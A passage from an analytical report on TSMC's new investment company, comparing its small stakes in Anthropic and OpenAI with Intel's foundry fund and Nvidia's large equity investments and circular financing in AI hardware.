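The closest precedent is a US case about the chemicals company du Pont, which bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and became its main supplier of car paint and fabrics. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake broke the law, because du Pont had used it to win orders that other suppliers should have been able to compete for. TSMC would likewise be both a shareholder and a supplier. But General Motors made about half of all American cars, so a stake in it closed off a large part of the market to other suppliers. A 5% stake in a small chip startup would take very little business from Samsung and Intel, unless TSMC made exclusive agreements with many startups at once.

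A European case is more relevant to secrecy. In June 2025, the European Commission fined the rival food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for sharing sensitive information, dividing up markets and agreeing not to hire each other's staff. Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo, and the Commission found that this had made the collusion easier, although owning the stake was not itself illegal. TSMC doesn't compete with chip startups, so its risk would be in passing information between two competing startups that it partly owned. American law also restricts an investor's ability to place directors on the boards of competing companies, which is another reason for the fund to take few board seats.

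In its Form 20-F for 2024, TSMC told investors that it faced antitrust scrutiny from regulators in several jurisdictions. The European Commission asked TSMC for information in 2017, after GlobalFoundries reportedly complained about loyalty discounts and exclusive terms. The Commission brought no charges. IO+'s report on the new investment company, published the day after the approval, mentions no comment from a competition authority. An authority would have had little to assess before the company's first purchase.

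Because the fund's stakes will be small, an investigation is more likely to begin with a customer's complaint than with a routine filing. Nvidia or Apple could withstand the consequences of complaining, but a startup would have to decide whether to accuse the company that makes its only product.

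## The stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

TSMC's first purchase after the November meeting was a stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and was worth more than $1 trillion when it listed on 19 November. The board had also approved up to $500 million for shares in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Both stakes are far too small to give TSMC any influence over either company. They are also tiny compared with what the companies spend, which weakens most of the strategic reasons TSMC and outside analysts have given for the investments.

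### Anthropic shares at the public price

Most of the shares Anthropic sold that week went to the public in its initial public offering (IPO), and the rest went to seven companies in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors. TSMC's board had agreed to pay the IPO price, as Levytam reported in *Apple Chipmaker TSMC Approves Up to $1 Billion in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), so it set aside the money without knowing how many shares it would get. Anthropic had aimed for $70 to $78 a share, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), but the final price was $83. At the $74 midpoint of that range, $500 million would have bought about 6.76 million shares. TSMC's subsidiary TSMC Partners instead got 6,024,096 shares, the most it could buy within the board's limit, for what 钛媒体 reported as $499,999,968.

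That purchase is complete. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the placement had closed.

webindia123's *TSMC invests USD 500 million in Anthropic* (2026) puts the stake at 0.03% of the company. This is right if one counts about 18 billion shares, including those that Anthropic may still issue to employees, Amazon and others. Of the roughly 13.4 billion shares that existed after the IPO, TSMC owns about 0.045%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what TSMC will own in the long run, since Anthropic is likely to issue most of the extra shares eventually.

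TSMC received Class N shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to business partners. They have the same claim on profits as the public's Class A shares but carry no votes, except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They generally convert into voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. TSMC gave up little by accepting non-voting shares, because Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through another class of share and a trust chooses most of the directors.

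TSMC will have to hold most or all of its stake until about May 2027. It signed no lock-up agreement, but American rules generally make buyers of privately placed shares wait six months before selling them on a stock exchange.

So far TSMC has a good paper profit on its Anthropic stake. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, making the stake worth $585 million. A day later they closed at $88.91, as Zinner reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), and the stake fell to $536 million. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the IPO price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At roughly $120 a share, the stake was worth about $725 million. TSMC had gained about $225 million on paper in two weeks, while the 2021 emerging fund had gained about $154 million in more than five years. The emerging fund's percentage return was much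 higher, but TSMC had put four times as much money into Anthropic as that fund had invested.

### OpenAI preferred shares

The OpenAI purchase had been authorised but not made when webindia123 reported on the Anthropic shares on 20 November. OpenAI's latest target private valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that valuation, $500 million would buy 0.04% of the company. OpenAI had already lowered the target, so TSMC may have lost nothing by waiting.

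A preferred shareholder's right to get its money back first is worth less at OpenAI than at a small startup. Few companies could afford to buy OpenAI even at half its target valuation, and competition authorities would probably object to most of those that could. If OpenAI collapsed, it would have to pay its lenders and the companies that rent it computing power before any shareholder. TSMC would normally lose its right to be repaid first if OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, which EconoTimes treats as a possibility.

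More important in practice for TSMC, OpenAI's shares do not trade every day as Anthropic's do. TSMC will have to estimate what an OpenAI stake is worth, probably from the price in the latest funding round, and it may need OpenAI's permission to sell.

### The smallest of seven buyers

The seven buyers in Anthropic's placement paid about $26.0 billion in total. Five of them supply Anthropic directly, and two supply it through other companies.

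| Buyer | Amount | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Cloud computing and AI chips |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Leased computing equipment |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | Memory, through companies that sell AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Cloud computing |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Manufacturing, through companies that design AI chips |

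Newtalk had reported the day before the IPO that TSMC would be the smallest buyer. It paid 1.9% of the total.

Several of the larger buyers had made earlier promises. Cape Fear Advisors found in the prospectus that AMD's purchase met part of a commitment from its July agreement to supply Anthropic with hardware. Nvidia had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion, and Google exercised an existing option. Zinner points out that Google's purchase also reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it, from $20 billion to $10 billion, so some of that money might have arrived anyway. TSMC's board approved its own purchase only nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

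Some of the other investors also have large contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic is due to pay Broadcom about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and Broadcom's $1 billion investment is less than 1% of that rent. Anthropic also owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033. According to Cape Fear Advisors, TSMC appears in the prospectus's risk factors as the foundry behind Anthropic's dependence on Taiwan. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) similarly reports that Anthropic relies for its computing on only a few chip and memory makers, most of them East Asian.

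Anthropic may therefore have wanted TSMC as a shareholder more than TSMC wanted the shares. If Anthropic hoped for better access to chips, the stake probably won't provide it. TSMC allocates wafers to chip designers, and the stake gives it almost no reason to favour those that supply Anthropic. If extra chips raised Anthropic's annual profit by $1 billion, TSMC's share of the increase would be about $450,000. Setting the same limit for both laboratories helped TSMC avoid taking sides between them. Meta, which develops competing models and its own AI chips, might still have preferred TSMC to hold shares in neither.

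### How the laboratories' spending reaches TSMC

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5 billion on short-term computing that quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing in future.

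Little of that will reach TSMC, because several other companies take their share first. Suppose Anthropic pays a cloud company $100 to use Nvidia chips. The contracts are private, so this split is a rough guess. The cloud company might spend $60 on equipment, with the rest covering buildings, electricity, staff and profit. About $40 of the $60 might go to Nvidia. Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of its sales as gross profit, which leaves $10 for making the chips and buying their memory. TSMC might get half of that, or $5.

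At that rate, Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments would bring TSMC about $45 billion over the years they cover. The true figure could easily be half or twice that, but it would still be many times the $500 million that TSMC paid for its shares, and TSMC depended heavily on Anthropic's success long before it bought them.

Anthropic rents equipment from Broadcom, which pays TSMC to make the chips in it. Broadcom has also offered to lend Anthropic part of the rent. This is circular financing, in which a seller funds its own customer. The loans could reach $42 billion, at 9% interest that Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. On the full amount, the first year's interest would be about $3.8 billion, more than seven times TSMC's investment.

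TSMC is fairly well protected in this arrangement. Broadcom has to pay for the chips long before Anthropic finishes paying the rent, so if Anthropic ran out of money, Broadcom would take most of the immediate loss. TSMC would suffer later, when Broadcom ordered fewer wafers.

### Jalapeño and other custom chips

OpenAI's money can also reach TSMC more directly, through an AI chip called Jalapeño that OpenAI has developed with Broadcom for its own use. An unnamed industry analyst told Newtalk that TSMC makes the first version at its 3-nanometre node, which makes OpenAI a direct customer of TSMC. "Direct" may be a slight stretch, because if Broadcom deals with TSMC for OpenAI as it does for Google, TSMC's accounts will show the sales as Broadcom's.

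More of OpenAI's money can reach TSMC if OpenAI orders a custom chip instead of buying from Nvidia. Suppose it has $1 billion to spend on processors. If it buys them from Nvidia, about $250 million goes to manufacturing, memory and other production costs. If it orders a custom chip and Broadcom keeps a gross profit of 55%, about $450 million goes to those costs, so TSMC and the memory makers would share 80% more. But OpenAI would also have to pay its own chip engineers, and its first design may do less work per wafer than a chip from Nvidia, which has far more experience.

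Anthropic has a chip team too, but for now the company mostly uses processors that other companies designed. A new AI chip usually takes two or three years to go from early plans to volume production, so TSMC may wait some time for large orders for the team's chips.

TSMC will probably make most of the laboratories' processors, whichever ones they choose. It already makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A stake might help TSMC if a laboratory were considering Samsung or Intel for its first chip, but OpenAI and Broadcom chose TSMC for Jalapeño before TSMC's board approved buying any OpenAI shares.

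### Why TSMC might want the shares

Kevin Zhang, the TSMC executive who explained the new investment company, said the two purchases would strengthen the AI ecosystem that TSMC is part of, Newtalk reported. DIGITIMES' headline on his remarks described a bet on a "positive cycle" in AI infrastructure. In such a cycle, better models bring the labs more revenue, which they spend on computing. Chip designers then order more wafers, and the extra chips help the labs build better models.

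This is a fair description of how TSMC's business has grown, but TSMC's $500 million adds very little to the loop. If Anthropic spent all of it on computing, TSMC would get back about $25 million in sales, based on the same rough split as before. Taking part may matter more than the money, since Anthropic's executives will presumably remember which suppliers did. But TSMC is so hard to replace that it needs their goodwill less than any other company in the placement does.

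石立康, a research manager at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, told Newtalk that TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies all need the two laboratories to succeed. 石 argued that these companies should help the laboratories raise enough money for at least two years, so that they can finish their data centres and pay for their computing. After that, the laboratories could become steadily profitable. The best outcome for TSMC would be for Anthropic and OpenAI to pull ahead of their Chinese competitors, one among businesses and the other among consumers. American cloud companies would then keep their lead and continue to buy chips from TSMC's customers.

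石 is right about TSMC's interest in the outcome, but the stake does almost nothing to bring it about. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion, or $190 million a day, so TSMC's money would cover less than three days. Zinner cites Anthropic's own estimate that the IPO and the placement together left it with about $117 billion. That would cover 20 months of costs at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. Anthropic's costs will rise as more of its computing contracts begin, but it would have been just as safe without TSMC's money.

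The argument works better for the seven suppliers as a group, whose $26 billion would pay for more than four months of Anthropic's costs. But the other six had put in $25.5 billion, and TSMC would have benefited from that without spending anything. OpenAI may need the help more, because it can't yet raise money from the public, but $500 million is still a small sum for a company that hopes to be worth $1.25 trillion.

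A third explanation, which the semiconductor veteran 吳金榮 gave to Newtalk, is that the stakes would give TSMC a clearer view of final demand. This explanation is weakest for the Anthropic stake, because American rules generally stop a listed company from giving important news to one shareholder before the rest, unless that shareholder agrees to keep it secret. Anthropic's public filings are useful, and one disclosed the $895.4 billion of computing commitments, but TSMC could have read them without buying a stake.

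OpenAI is still private, and investors in private companies often negotiate a right to regular accounts. If TSMC gets that right with its preferred shares, it might spot problems a few months before other suppliers do. But it would probably learn more from the orders for Jalapeño, because the number of chips OpenAI and Broadcom are prepared to pay for is a better guide to demand than a forecast meant for investors.

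TSMC might also hope to depend less on Nvidia, its largest customer, though this is only an inference from TSMC's position. Zhang did not give this reason in the remarks that Newtalk reported. If the laboratories used more custom chips, TSMC's orders would come from more designers, and Nvidia would have less power to bargain over prices. But much of the work might just move to Broadcom, another very large customer. The shares are also unlikely to encourage this change. Nvidia invested 20 times as much as TSMC in the same placement, so if owning shares gave a supplier any say over which chips Anthropic used, Nvidia would have more.

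Given the size of the stake, the best explanation is that TSMC expected to make money. In its filing, TSMC described the Anthropic purchase as mainly an equity investment, according to webindia123. It paid $83 a share, and the shares opened for trading at $111.50. TSMC could have gotten a better price by investing earlier, since Anthropic raised money in May at a $965 billion valuation, compared with about $1.5 trillion at the IPO using the broadest share count.

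Even a very good return would hardly change TSMC's results. If Anthropic's shares doubled from the IPO price, TSMC would gain $500 million, about two days' profit. The investment also adds to TSMC's existing risk, because a collapse in AI demand would reduce its wafer orders and the value of the investment at the same time. TSMC's own shareholders might reasonably say they can buy Anthropic shares themselves, though few of them could have bought as many as they wanted at $83.

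## Intel's $1 billion fund for its foundry business

In February 2022, Intel announced a fund to help its foundry business, which had few customers. The fund was much like TSMC's new investment company but had twice the budget. Nearly five years later, public records link only a few small investments to it, and none of the companies that received them is known to have become a significant customer of Intel's factories. Intel's foundry has since signed some large customers, but probably for reasons unrelated to the fund.

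### What the fund offered

For most of its history Intel made chips almost entirely for itself. In 2021 it set up Intel Foundry Services to make them for other companies too. But most chips include licensed designs, which the licensor has to adapt to each foundry's process. Suppose adapting a design costs $5 million, and each customer then pays $1 million for a licence. The licensor would make $15 million at TSMC, where 20 customers might want the design, but lose $3 million at Intel, where only two might. So it doesn't adapt the design for Intel, and companies that need it stay away.

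A foundry can break this deadlock by paying for some of the work itself. Intel (2022) gave the fund four priorities: licensed designs, design software, new chip architectures and advanced packaging. Intel Capital, the company's venture capital arm, would run the fund with the foundry business. They could buy shares in startups, help established partners expand, or pay for new capabilities that foundry customers needed. Intel Capital also offered technical collaboration and "funded development". It planned to check whether a company was relevant to the fund's goals before assessing it as an investment.

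Intel promised extra help to companies using RISC-V, an instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands) that anyone can use without paying a licence fee. The help included priority on shared test runs, design support and development boards. Intel named four RISC-V partners (Andes, Esperanto, SiFive and Ventana), but did not say the fund would buy shares in them.

Intel also promised to work on an open standard for connecting chiplets, small chips that a designer combines in one package. This was sensible for a newcomer because a common connection would let a customer keep its main processor at TSMC and try Intel for one chiplet, or just for the packaging, which is much less risky than moving a whole product. But an open standard also helps competitors. Intel developed the standard, called UCIe, and donated it to an industry consortium that TSMC helped found.

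### How much of the $1 billion is visible

The fund's clearest investment is in Eliyan, a Californian startup that designs connections between chiplets. In November 2022, Eliyan announced a $40 million funding round and described itself as part of Intel's foundry fund (Eliyan, 2022). Tracker Capital led the round, and Intel Capital was one of several other investors. The amount Intel Capital invested is not public.

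The same announcement reported that Eliyan had just taped out its technology at TSMC, while Eliyan and Intel's foundry would only "continue to evaluate opportunities to collaborate". Eliyan raised $145 million at a $1 billion valuation in July 2026, according to Intel Capital's *Eliyan Achieves Unicorn Status with $145 Million Series C* (2026), so Intel may have a good paper profit on its shares.

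When Intel Capital described the fund, it also named Fabric8Labs and Motivo as recent investments. Fabric8Labs prints fine metal parts, including ones that cool chips, and Motivo makes chip-design software. But Intel Capital had led funding rounds for both companies about six months before Intel announced the fund (Fabric8Labs, 2021; Motivo, 2021).

| Company | Date | Whole funding round | Link to the fund |
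|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric8Labs | July 2021 | $19.3 million | Intel Capital named it when describing the fund |
| Motivo | August 2021 | $12 million | Intel Capital named it when describing the fund |
| Eliyan | November 2022 | $40 million | Eliyan's announcement called it part of the fund |

The three rounds total $71.3 million, which is about 7% of the $1 billion, and Eliyan's round alone equals 4%. Intel Capital did not supply all of this money, so the rounds account for a smaller share of the fund.

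Longer lists of companies are hard to use. Intel Capital's *Intel Celebrates Launch of Intel Foundry with Customers, Founders, and Industry Heavyweights* named nine of its portfolio companies that had featured at Intel's first foundry conference in February 2024, including Ayar Labs, the optical startup that VentureTech also backed. It gave no amounts and did not specify which of the nine had received money from the fund. Intel Capital had invested in at least one of them, the AI chip company SambaNova, in 2019.

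The fund may have spent far more than appears in these records. Intel Capital mentioned other investments it had not yet announced, and a contract to develop a design or a tool would not appear in news of startup funding rounds.

Intel Capital's history provides a rough baseline for the fund. Intel said in 2022 that it had invested more than $5 billion in 120 companies connected with chip manufacturing over 30 years, or about $167 million a year and $42 million per company. At that pace, Intel Capital would have put about $800 million into 19 such companies between February 2022 and December 2026 without the new fund. If Intel planned to spend the $1 billion over five years, it was promising only about $33 million a year more than its long-run average. Its recent average was probably higher, in which case the fund may have added nothing. Intel also used two 2021 investments as examples, which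 suggests that it was partly relabeling what Intel Capital already did.

Intel Capital has publicised meeting a spending target before. In 2015 it pledged $125 million over five years to companies with diverse leadership, and it later reported reaching that goal two years early, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Capital Invests $132 Million in 11 Disruptive Technology Startups*. Intel does not appear to have published a similar total for the foundry fund. In June 2026, more than four years after the announcement, the fund's web page still stated that Intel "is creating a fund" and listed no recipients. A neglected web page is weak evidence by itself, but together with the lack of a total, it suggests that Intel spent well under $1 billion or stopped treating the fund as a separate budget.

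The $1 billion figure was a poor guide to how much new money companies would get. To estimate that, a founder would have needed to know how long Intel had to spend the money, how much of it was for buying shares, and how much Intel Capital would have invested anyway. The money TSMC puts into its new company should be easier to check, because TSMC's accounts list what it has paid into each of its funds.

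### Two changes of plan for Intel Capital

Pat Gelsinger, the chief executive who announced the foundry fund, left Intel in December 2024, near the end of a year in which the company lost almost $19 billion. In January 2025, Intel (2025) announced that it would turn Intel Capital into an independent firm with a new name. Intel would remain a major investor, but the firm could also raise money from others. Intel Capital had more than $5 billion in assets at the time and expected to start operating separately in the second half of the year.

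Independence would probably have weakened the link to the foundry. A pension fund that invested in the new firm would want a profit and would have no reason to care whether a startup's software worked with Intel's process.

Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025 and cancelled the separation a month later. He told analysts that Intel would "monetize our existing portfolio" and be more selective about new investments that supported its strategy. "We need to get our balance sheet healthy," he said. In *Intel's spin off reversal puts Intel Capital at a crossroads*, Garfinkle (2025) took this to mean that Intel might sell some of its stakes to other investors and make fewer new investments. CTech described the new approach as more disciplined.

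In January, Intel's venture arm was about to leave the company, and by late April it was staying but looking for stakes to sell. This was awkward for the startups it had backed, and neither plan had much to do with how they were performing. The venture investor Patrick Eggen told Garfinkle that downturns separate committed corporate investors from "fair-weather" ones. TSMC is far richer than Intel was in 2025, so it is less likely to need the cash, but its $500 million fund is so small that a new chief executive could drop it with little effect on the company's accounts.

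Intel Capital kept investing. It and the venture firm NEA led a $50 million round for Fabric8Labs in November 2025, according to a release carried by EvoNexus (2025). In October 2026, Intel Capital announced that it had joined a $125 million round for Salience Labs, which makes optical networking chips for AI data centres. The venture arm of AMD, one of Intel's main competitors, also took part.

In a 2026 essay for its 35th anniversary, Intel Capital listed foundry technology as one of its three main interests, alongside AI and data centres, and said it had more than 250 companies in its portfolio. The essay did not mention the $1 billion fund, but it described a newer programme that places Intel's engineers and other experts with portfolio companies. Such help may be more useful to a small chip company than another few million dollars.

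Tan's return to deal-making has also created a possible conflict of interest. Intel planned to put about $15 million more into SambaNova, raising its stake from 6.8% to 9%, according to Barchart's *Intel Wants to Invest More in SambaNova*. Tan, Intel's chief executive, was a venture capitalist for decades and is closely involved with SambaNova, so an outsider can't easily tell whether Intel chose the startup because the investment would benefit Intel or because Tan already had ties to it. Any corporate fund run by people with long careers in the industry can face this conflict, and it helps if someone with no interest in the startup approves the investment.

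### The customers Intel found

Intel reported foundry revenue of $895 million for 2022, the fund's first year, or about 1.4% of the company's revenue. This included sales of mask-writing machines by IMS, the subsidiary in which TSMC later agreed to buy a stake. Hart (2026) reports in *Intel's $2.1B Foundry Loss Fuels Open AI Chip Play* that by late 2026 Intel's foundry had signed Microsoft for its 18A process and Tesla for the next one, 14A. Hart also reports that foundry revenue had risen 31%, with an operating loss of nearly $2.1 billion. The growth figure is a poor measure of sales to outside customers, because since 2024 Intel has counted the chips it makes for its own products as foundry revenue.

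Microsoft and Tesla more likely wanted an alternative to TSMC, production in the United States, or the technology itself than Intel's venture money, which they did not need. Microsoft also works with Intel on much more than wafers. In November 2026, Intel (2026) announced a collaboration on Microsoft's cloud business that covers packaging, processors and security.

The fund's purpose was to make Intel's factories easier for other companies to use, so the wafers its recipients ordered are not a fair measure of it on their own. Fabric8Labs sells metal parts and Motivo sells software, so neither was likely to become a big foundry customer. The fund may have achieved its purpose, but nobody has published whether Microsoft's engineers used a tool or a licensed design that it paid for.

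The record gives less support to the idea that buying shares wins manufacturing orders. Eliyan taped out at TSMC in the same month it announced Intel's investment. Intel Capital also counts Astera Labs among its successes, and TSMC makes Astera's chips. Intel was barely in the foundry business when Astera chose its manufacturer, so that choice is weak evidence about the fund. Still, it shows that a startup can take one chipmaker's money and give its orders to another.

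A more direct approach is to pay for a particular chip on a particular process. In June 2022 Intel and the Spanish government planned to spend up to €400 million over ten years on a laboratory for RISC-V chips, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC and INTEL announce a joint laboratory* (2022). The laboratory has since produced a working test chip on the Intel 3 process, as HotHardware's *RISC-V Silicon Successfully Fabricated on Intel 3 In Major Chip Milestone* reports. In 2026 Intel also completed a defence-backed US government prototype programme tied to its 18A process, according to Hsiao's *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program* (2026). There is no sign that either project was part of the $1 billion fund. Test chips and prototypes bring in little revenue, but they give a design team experience with Intel's process, which Eliyan's tape-out at TSMC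 did not.

### Why spare capacity matters

A new customer is worth much more to a foundry with idle machines than to one already running at full capacity. Suppose a foundry invests $10 million in a startup, which then orders 500 wafers a year at $20,000 each. If the foundry has spare capacity, it might spend an extra $8,000 per wafer on materials, power and labour, since it has already paid for the building and the machines. The order would add $6 million a year to its profit. The foundry would recover its $10 million in 20 months, even if the startup's shares became worthless.

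At a full foundry, the startup's 500 wafers replace 500 that another customer would have bought at the same price. The order adds nothing to profit, so the foundry gains only if the shares rise in value or the startup keeps growing until there is room for it. Intel's position in 2022 was close to that of a foundry with spare capacity, while TSMC is full now. Intel also gave up little by offering startups priority on shared test runs, whereas at TSMC, giving one startup a place may delay another.

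TSMC also has little need for most of what Intel's fund was meant to buy. Suppliers of software and licensed designs already adapt their products to TSMC's processes at their own expense, because their customers use TSMC. If TSMC spent its $500 million as Intel described, much of it would pay for work those suppliers would do anyway. The exceptions are new technologies such as optical connections, where even TSMC has few customers so far and a supplier might hesitate to do the same. Otherwise, TSMC has better uses for the money, such as investing in suppliers that could relieve its shortages and startups that will need wafers after its new fabs open.

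On 1 December 2026, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said that some foundry customers were considering buying shares in Intel, according to EconoTimes' *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments* (2026). He did not name them. According to Shilov's *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (2026), they want to secure future production capacity and are also considering paying in advance, though Intel says it does not need to raise money.

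In 2022 Intel was offering to invest in companies to attract customers to its foundry. Customers may now invest in Intel to secure a supply of chips, though Nvidia's existing stake shows that such an investment need not come with a large manufacturing order. But if customers will pay a loss-making foundry to secure supply, they would presumably pay TSMC too.

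## Nvidia's investments in its customers and suppliers

Nvidia, TSMC's largest customer, spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026. That is 116 times the budget of TSMC's new investment company and nearly 12 times what Nvidia spent in the same months of 2025 (Osmonbekov, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*, 2026). Much of the money went to companies that buy or rent Nvidia's chips, so critics ask how much of the demand for those chips Nvidia is funding.

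### The size of the programme

Nvidia invested a net $1.3 billion in private companies in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, $17.4 billion in the next fiscal year, and $31.0 billion in the six months after that. By outside counts, it joined more than 60 venture funding rounds in 2025, but a few very large purchases matter far more than the number of deals.

In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) valued its stakes in private companies at $47.9 billion and its stakes in listed ones at $47.7 billion. It has also made several kinds of promise that may cost it money later.

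| Item | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in the nine months to October 2026 | $58.1 billion | Already paid |
| Promised share purchases, July 2026 | $25 billion | Mostly by January 2027, if conditions are met |
| Promises to rent computing from AI cloud companies, October 2026 | $32 billion | Over several years, unless others rent it |
| Guarantees of customers' obligations, October 2026 | $118 billion | Only if customers default |

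The first two rows probably overlap, since Nvidia may have paid some of the $25 billion between July and October. The third row covers small cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia promises to rent computing power from them, and they can rent it to someone else if they get a better price.

Larger totals are a poor guide to how much Nvidia invests in other companies. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) puts its commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That appears to be the sum of the $118 billion in guarantees, the $32 billion for AI clouds and $390 billion of other commitments. Most of the $390 billion is probably for memory and manufacturing capacity. In July, the equivalent figure was $366 billion, of which only $25 billion was for shares.

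### Anthropic and OpenAI: promises and payments

In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud computing that runs on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and Anthropic also agreed to work together on design and engineering (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's February 2026 funding round included some of the promised money, but the companies did not disclose how much. The clearest payment is the $10.0 billion Nvidia spent in the November 2026 private placement for about 120 million shares, or 0.9% of the company. The $58.1 billion does not include this purchase because Nvidia paid after 25 October.

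Anthropic got cash and help running its models on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia got the shares and, probably more important, a larger role supplying a laboratory that had relied heavily on chips from Google and Amazon. If 40% of Anthropic's $30 billion cloud bill reached Nvidia, the same rough share used earlier for cloud spending, Nvidia would take in $12 billion, of which about $9 billion would be gross profit.

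Nvidia's promise to OpenAI was much larger, and Nvidia has paid a smaller share of it. In September 2025 it signed a nonbinding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Those systems would use as much electricity as several large cities. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, soon played down the chance that it would invest the full $100 billion.

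In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's rent and power payments for a data centre that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio. The guarantee needs little cash at first, but if OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover up to $105 billion in total. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. The guarantee grows as SB Energy completes each of the site's nine phases and shrinks over each phase's 20-year lease. It ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. Nvidia expects the first phase to be completed in its 2029 fiscal year.

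Nvidia expects to sell $150 billion to $200 billion of equipment for the site with each generation of hardware, according to a passage quoted by Jon Peddie Research. At its current gross margin of about 75%, one generation would earn it $112 billion to $150 billion in gross profit, more than its maximum loss on the guarantee. But OpenAI has to find the money to pay for the equipment as well as the rent. If it fails before filling the site, Nvidia could owe part of the rent and miss many of the sales that were supposed to justify the risk.

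### Intel and the optics makers

Nvidia's investment in Intel is easier to follow because Nvidia paid the amount it announced. In September 2025 it agreed to buy $5 billion of new Intel shares at $23.28 each. It completed the purchase in late December, after American competition authorities cleared the deal, and received about 215 million shares, or roughly 4% of the company.

Nvidia's investment gave Intel cash it badly needed. The two companies also agreed to develop processors together, some for data centres that use Nvidia's AI chips and others for PCs with Nvidia's graphics built in. Nvidia did not promise to have Intel manufacture its AI chips.

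By late January 2026, Intel's shares were trading at about $45, and Nvidia had a paper gain of about $4.7 billion. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* lists the stake among the reasons for that quarter's $5.6 billion of net other income. The joint processors were not yet on sale, so it was too early to judge the partnership.

Two deals from March 2026 are closer to what TSMC has in mind for its suppliers. Nvidia invested $2 billion in each of two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, which make lasers and other optical parts, and separately promised to buy billions of dollars of their products. The suppliers got money to expand and some assurance that the extra output would sell, in return for shares and access to future production.

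This combination gives a supplier the cash and guaranteed orders it may need before it expands. TSMC could do the same, but only with smaller companies, because each of Nvidia's stakes cost four times the new fund's budget.

### Circular financing in numbers

Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in an AI company that spends 60% of the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets $600 million back as revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost $150 million to make, leaving $450 million of gross profit.

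| | Shares double | Shares keep their value | Buyer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss on the shares | +$1,000 million | 0 | −$1,000 million |
| Gross profit on the chips | +$450 million | +$450 million | +$450 million |
| Total | +$1,450 million | +$450 million | −$550 million |

The table assumes that the buyer could not have bought the chips without Nvidia's money. If another investor would have provided the money, Nvidia would have earned the $450 million anyway, and the buyer's failure would cost it the full $1 billion. Nvidia can't know which case applies. Investing in a startup that has many other willing investors probably adds little to Nvidia's sales, while investing in one that has none adds more, but that startup is also more likely to fail.

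The investment can also make Nvidia's accounts look better at first. Nvidia records the shares as an asset, not a cost, so it reports the profit on the chips as soon as it sells them, while a loss on the shares may appear years later. When a private company raises money at a higher price, Nvidia can record a gain on the shares it already holds. Its private and listed stakes produced net gains of $23.7 billion in the six months to July 2026, about 17% of its profit before tax.

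James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed". If spending on AI falls, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its stakes will lose value. Net gains on its stakes already fell to $1.8 billion in the quarter to October, from $7.8 billion in the previous quarter. The $1.8 billion includes a $1 billion loss on private companies.

Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, ran into this problem after lending heavily to its customers in the late 1990s. When many of them went bankrupt, it lost both the loans and the future orders. Nvidia mostly buys shares instead, so its customers have nothing to repay. Shares are riskier for Nvidia than loans, because lenders are repaid before shareholders in a bankruptcy. Nvidia's guarantees are more like Lucent's loans.

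### How much of the demand is Nvidia's own money?

Nvidia's spending on shares has grown much faster than its revenue. When Fortune described investors' doubts about the stakes in November 2025, Nvidia had spent about $5 billion on shares in nine months, or 3% of its revenue. The usual defence, that the investments are small relative to Nvidia's sales, was a good argument then. In the same nine months of 2026, Nvidia spent 20% of its revenue on shares, even though revenue had roughly doubled.

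Nvidia must be funding less than 20% of its own sales. If its investments all went to customers who spent 60% of the money on its chips, about $35 billion would come back to Nvidia, or 12% of its revenue for the nine months. The figure is probably lower, because some of the money went to suppliers, and customers have not yet spent all of the rest. However, a company with $1 billion from Nvidia may find it easier to borrow another $1 billion, which it could also spend on chips. Even so, money from other sources almost certainly pays for the great majority of Nvidia's sales.

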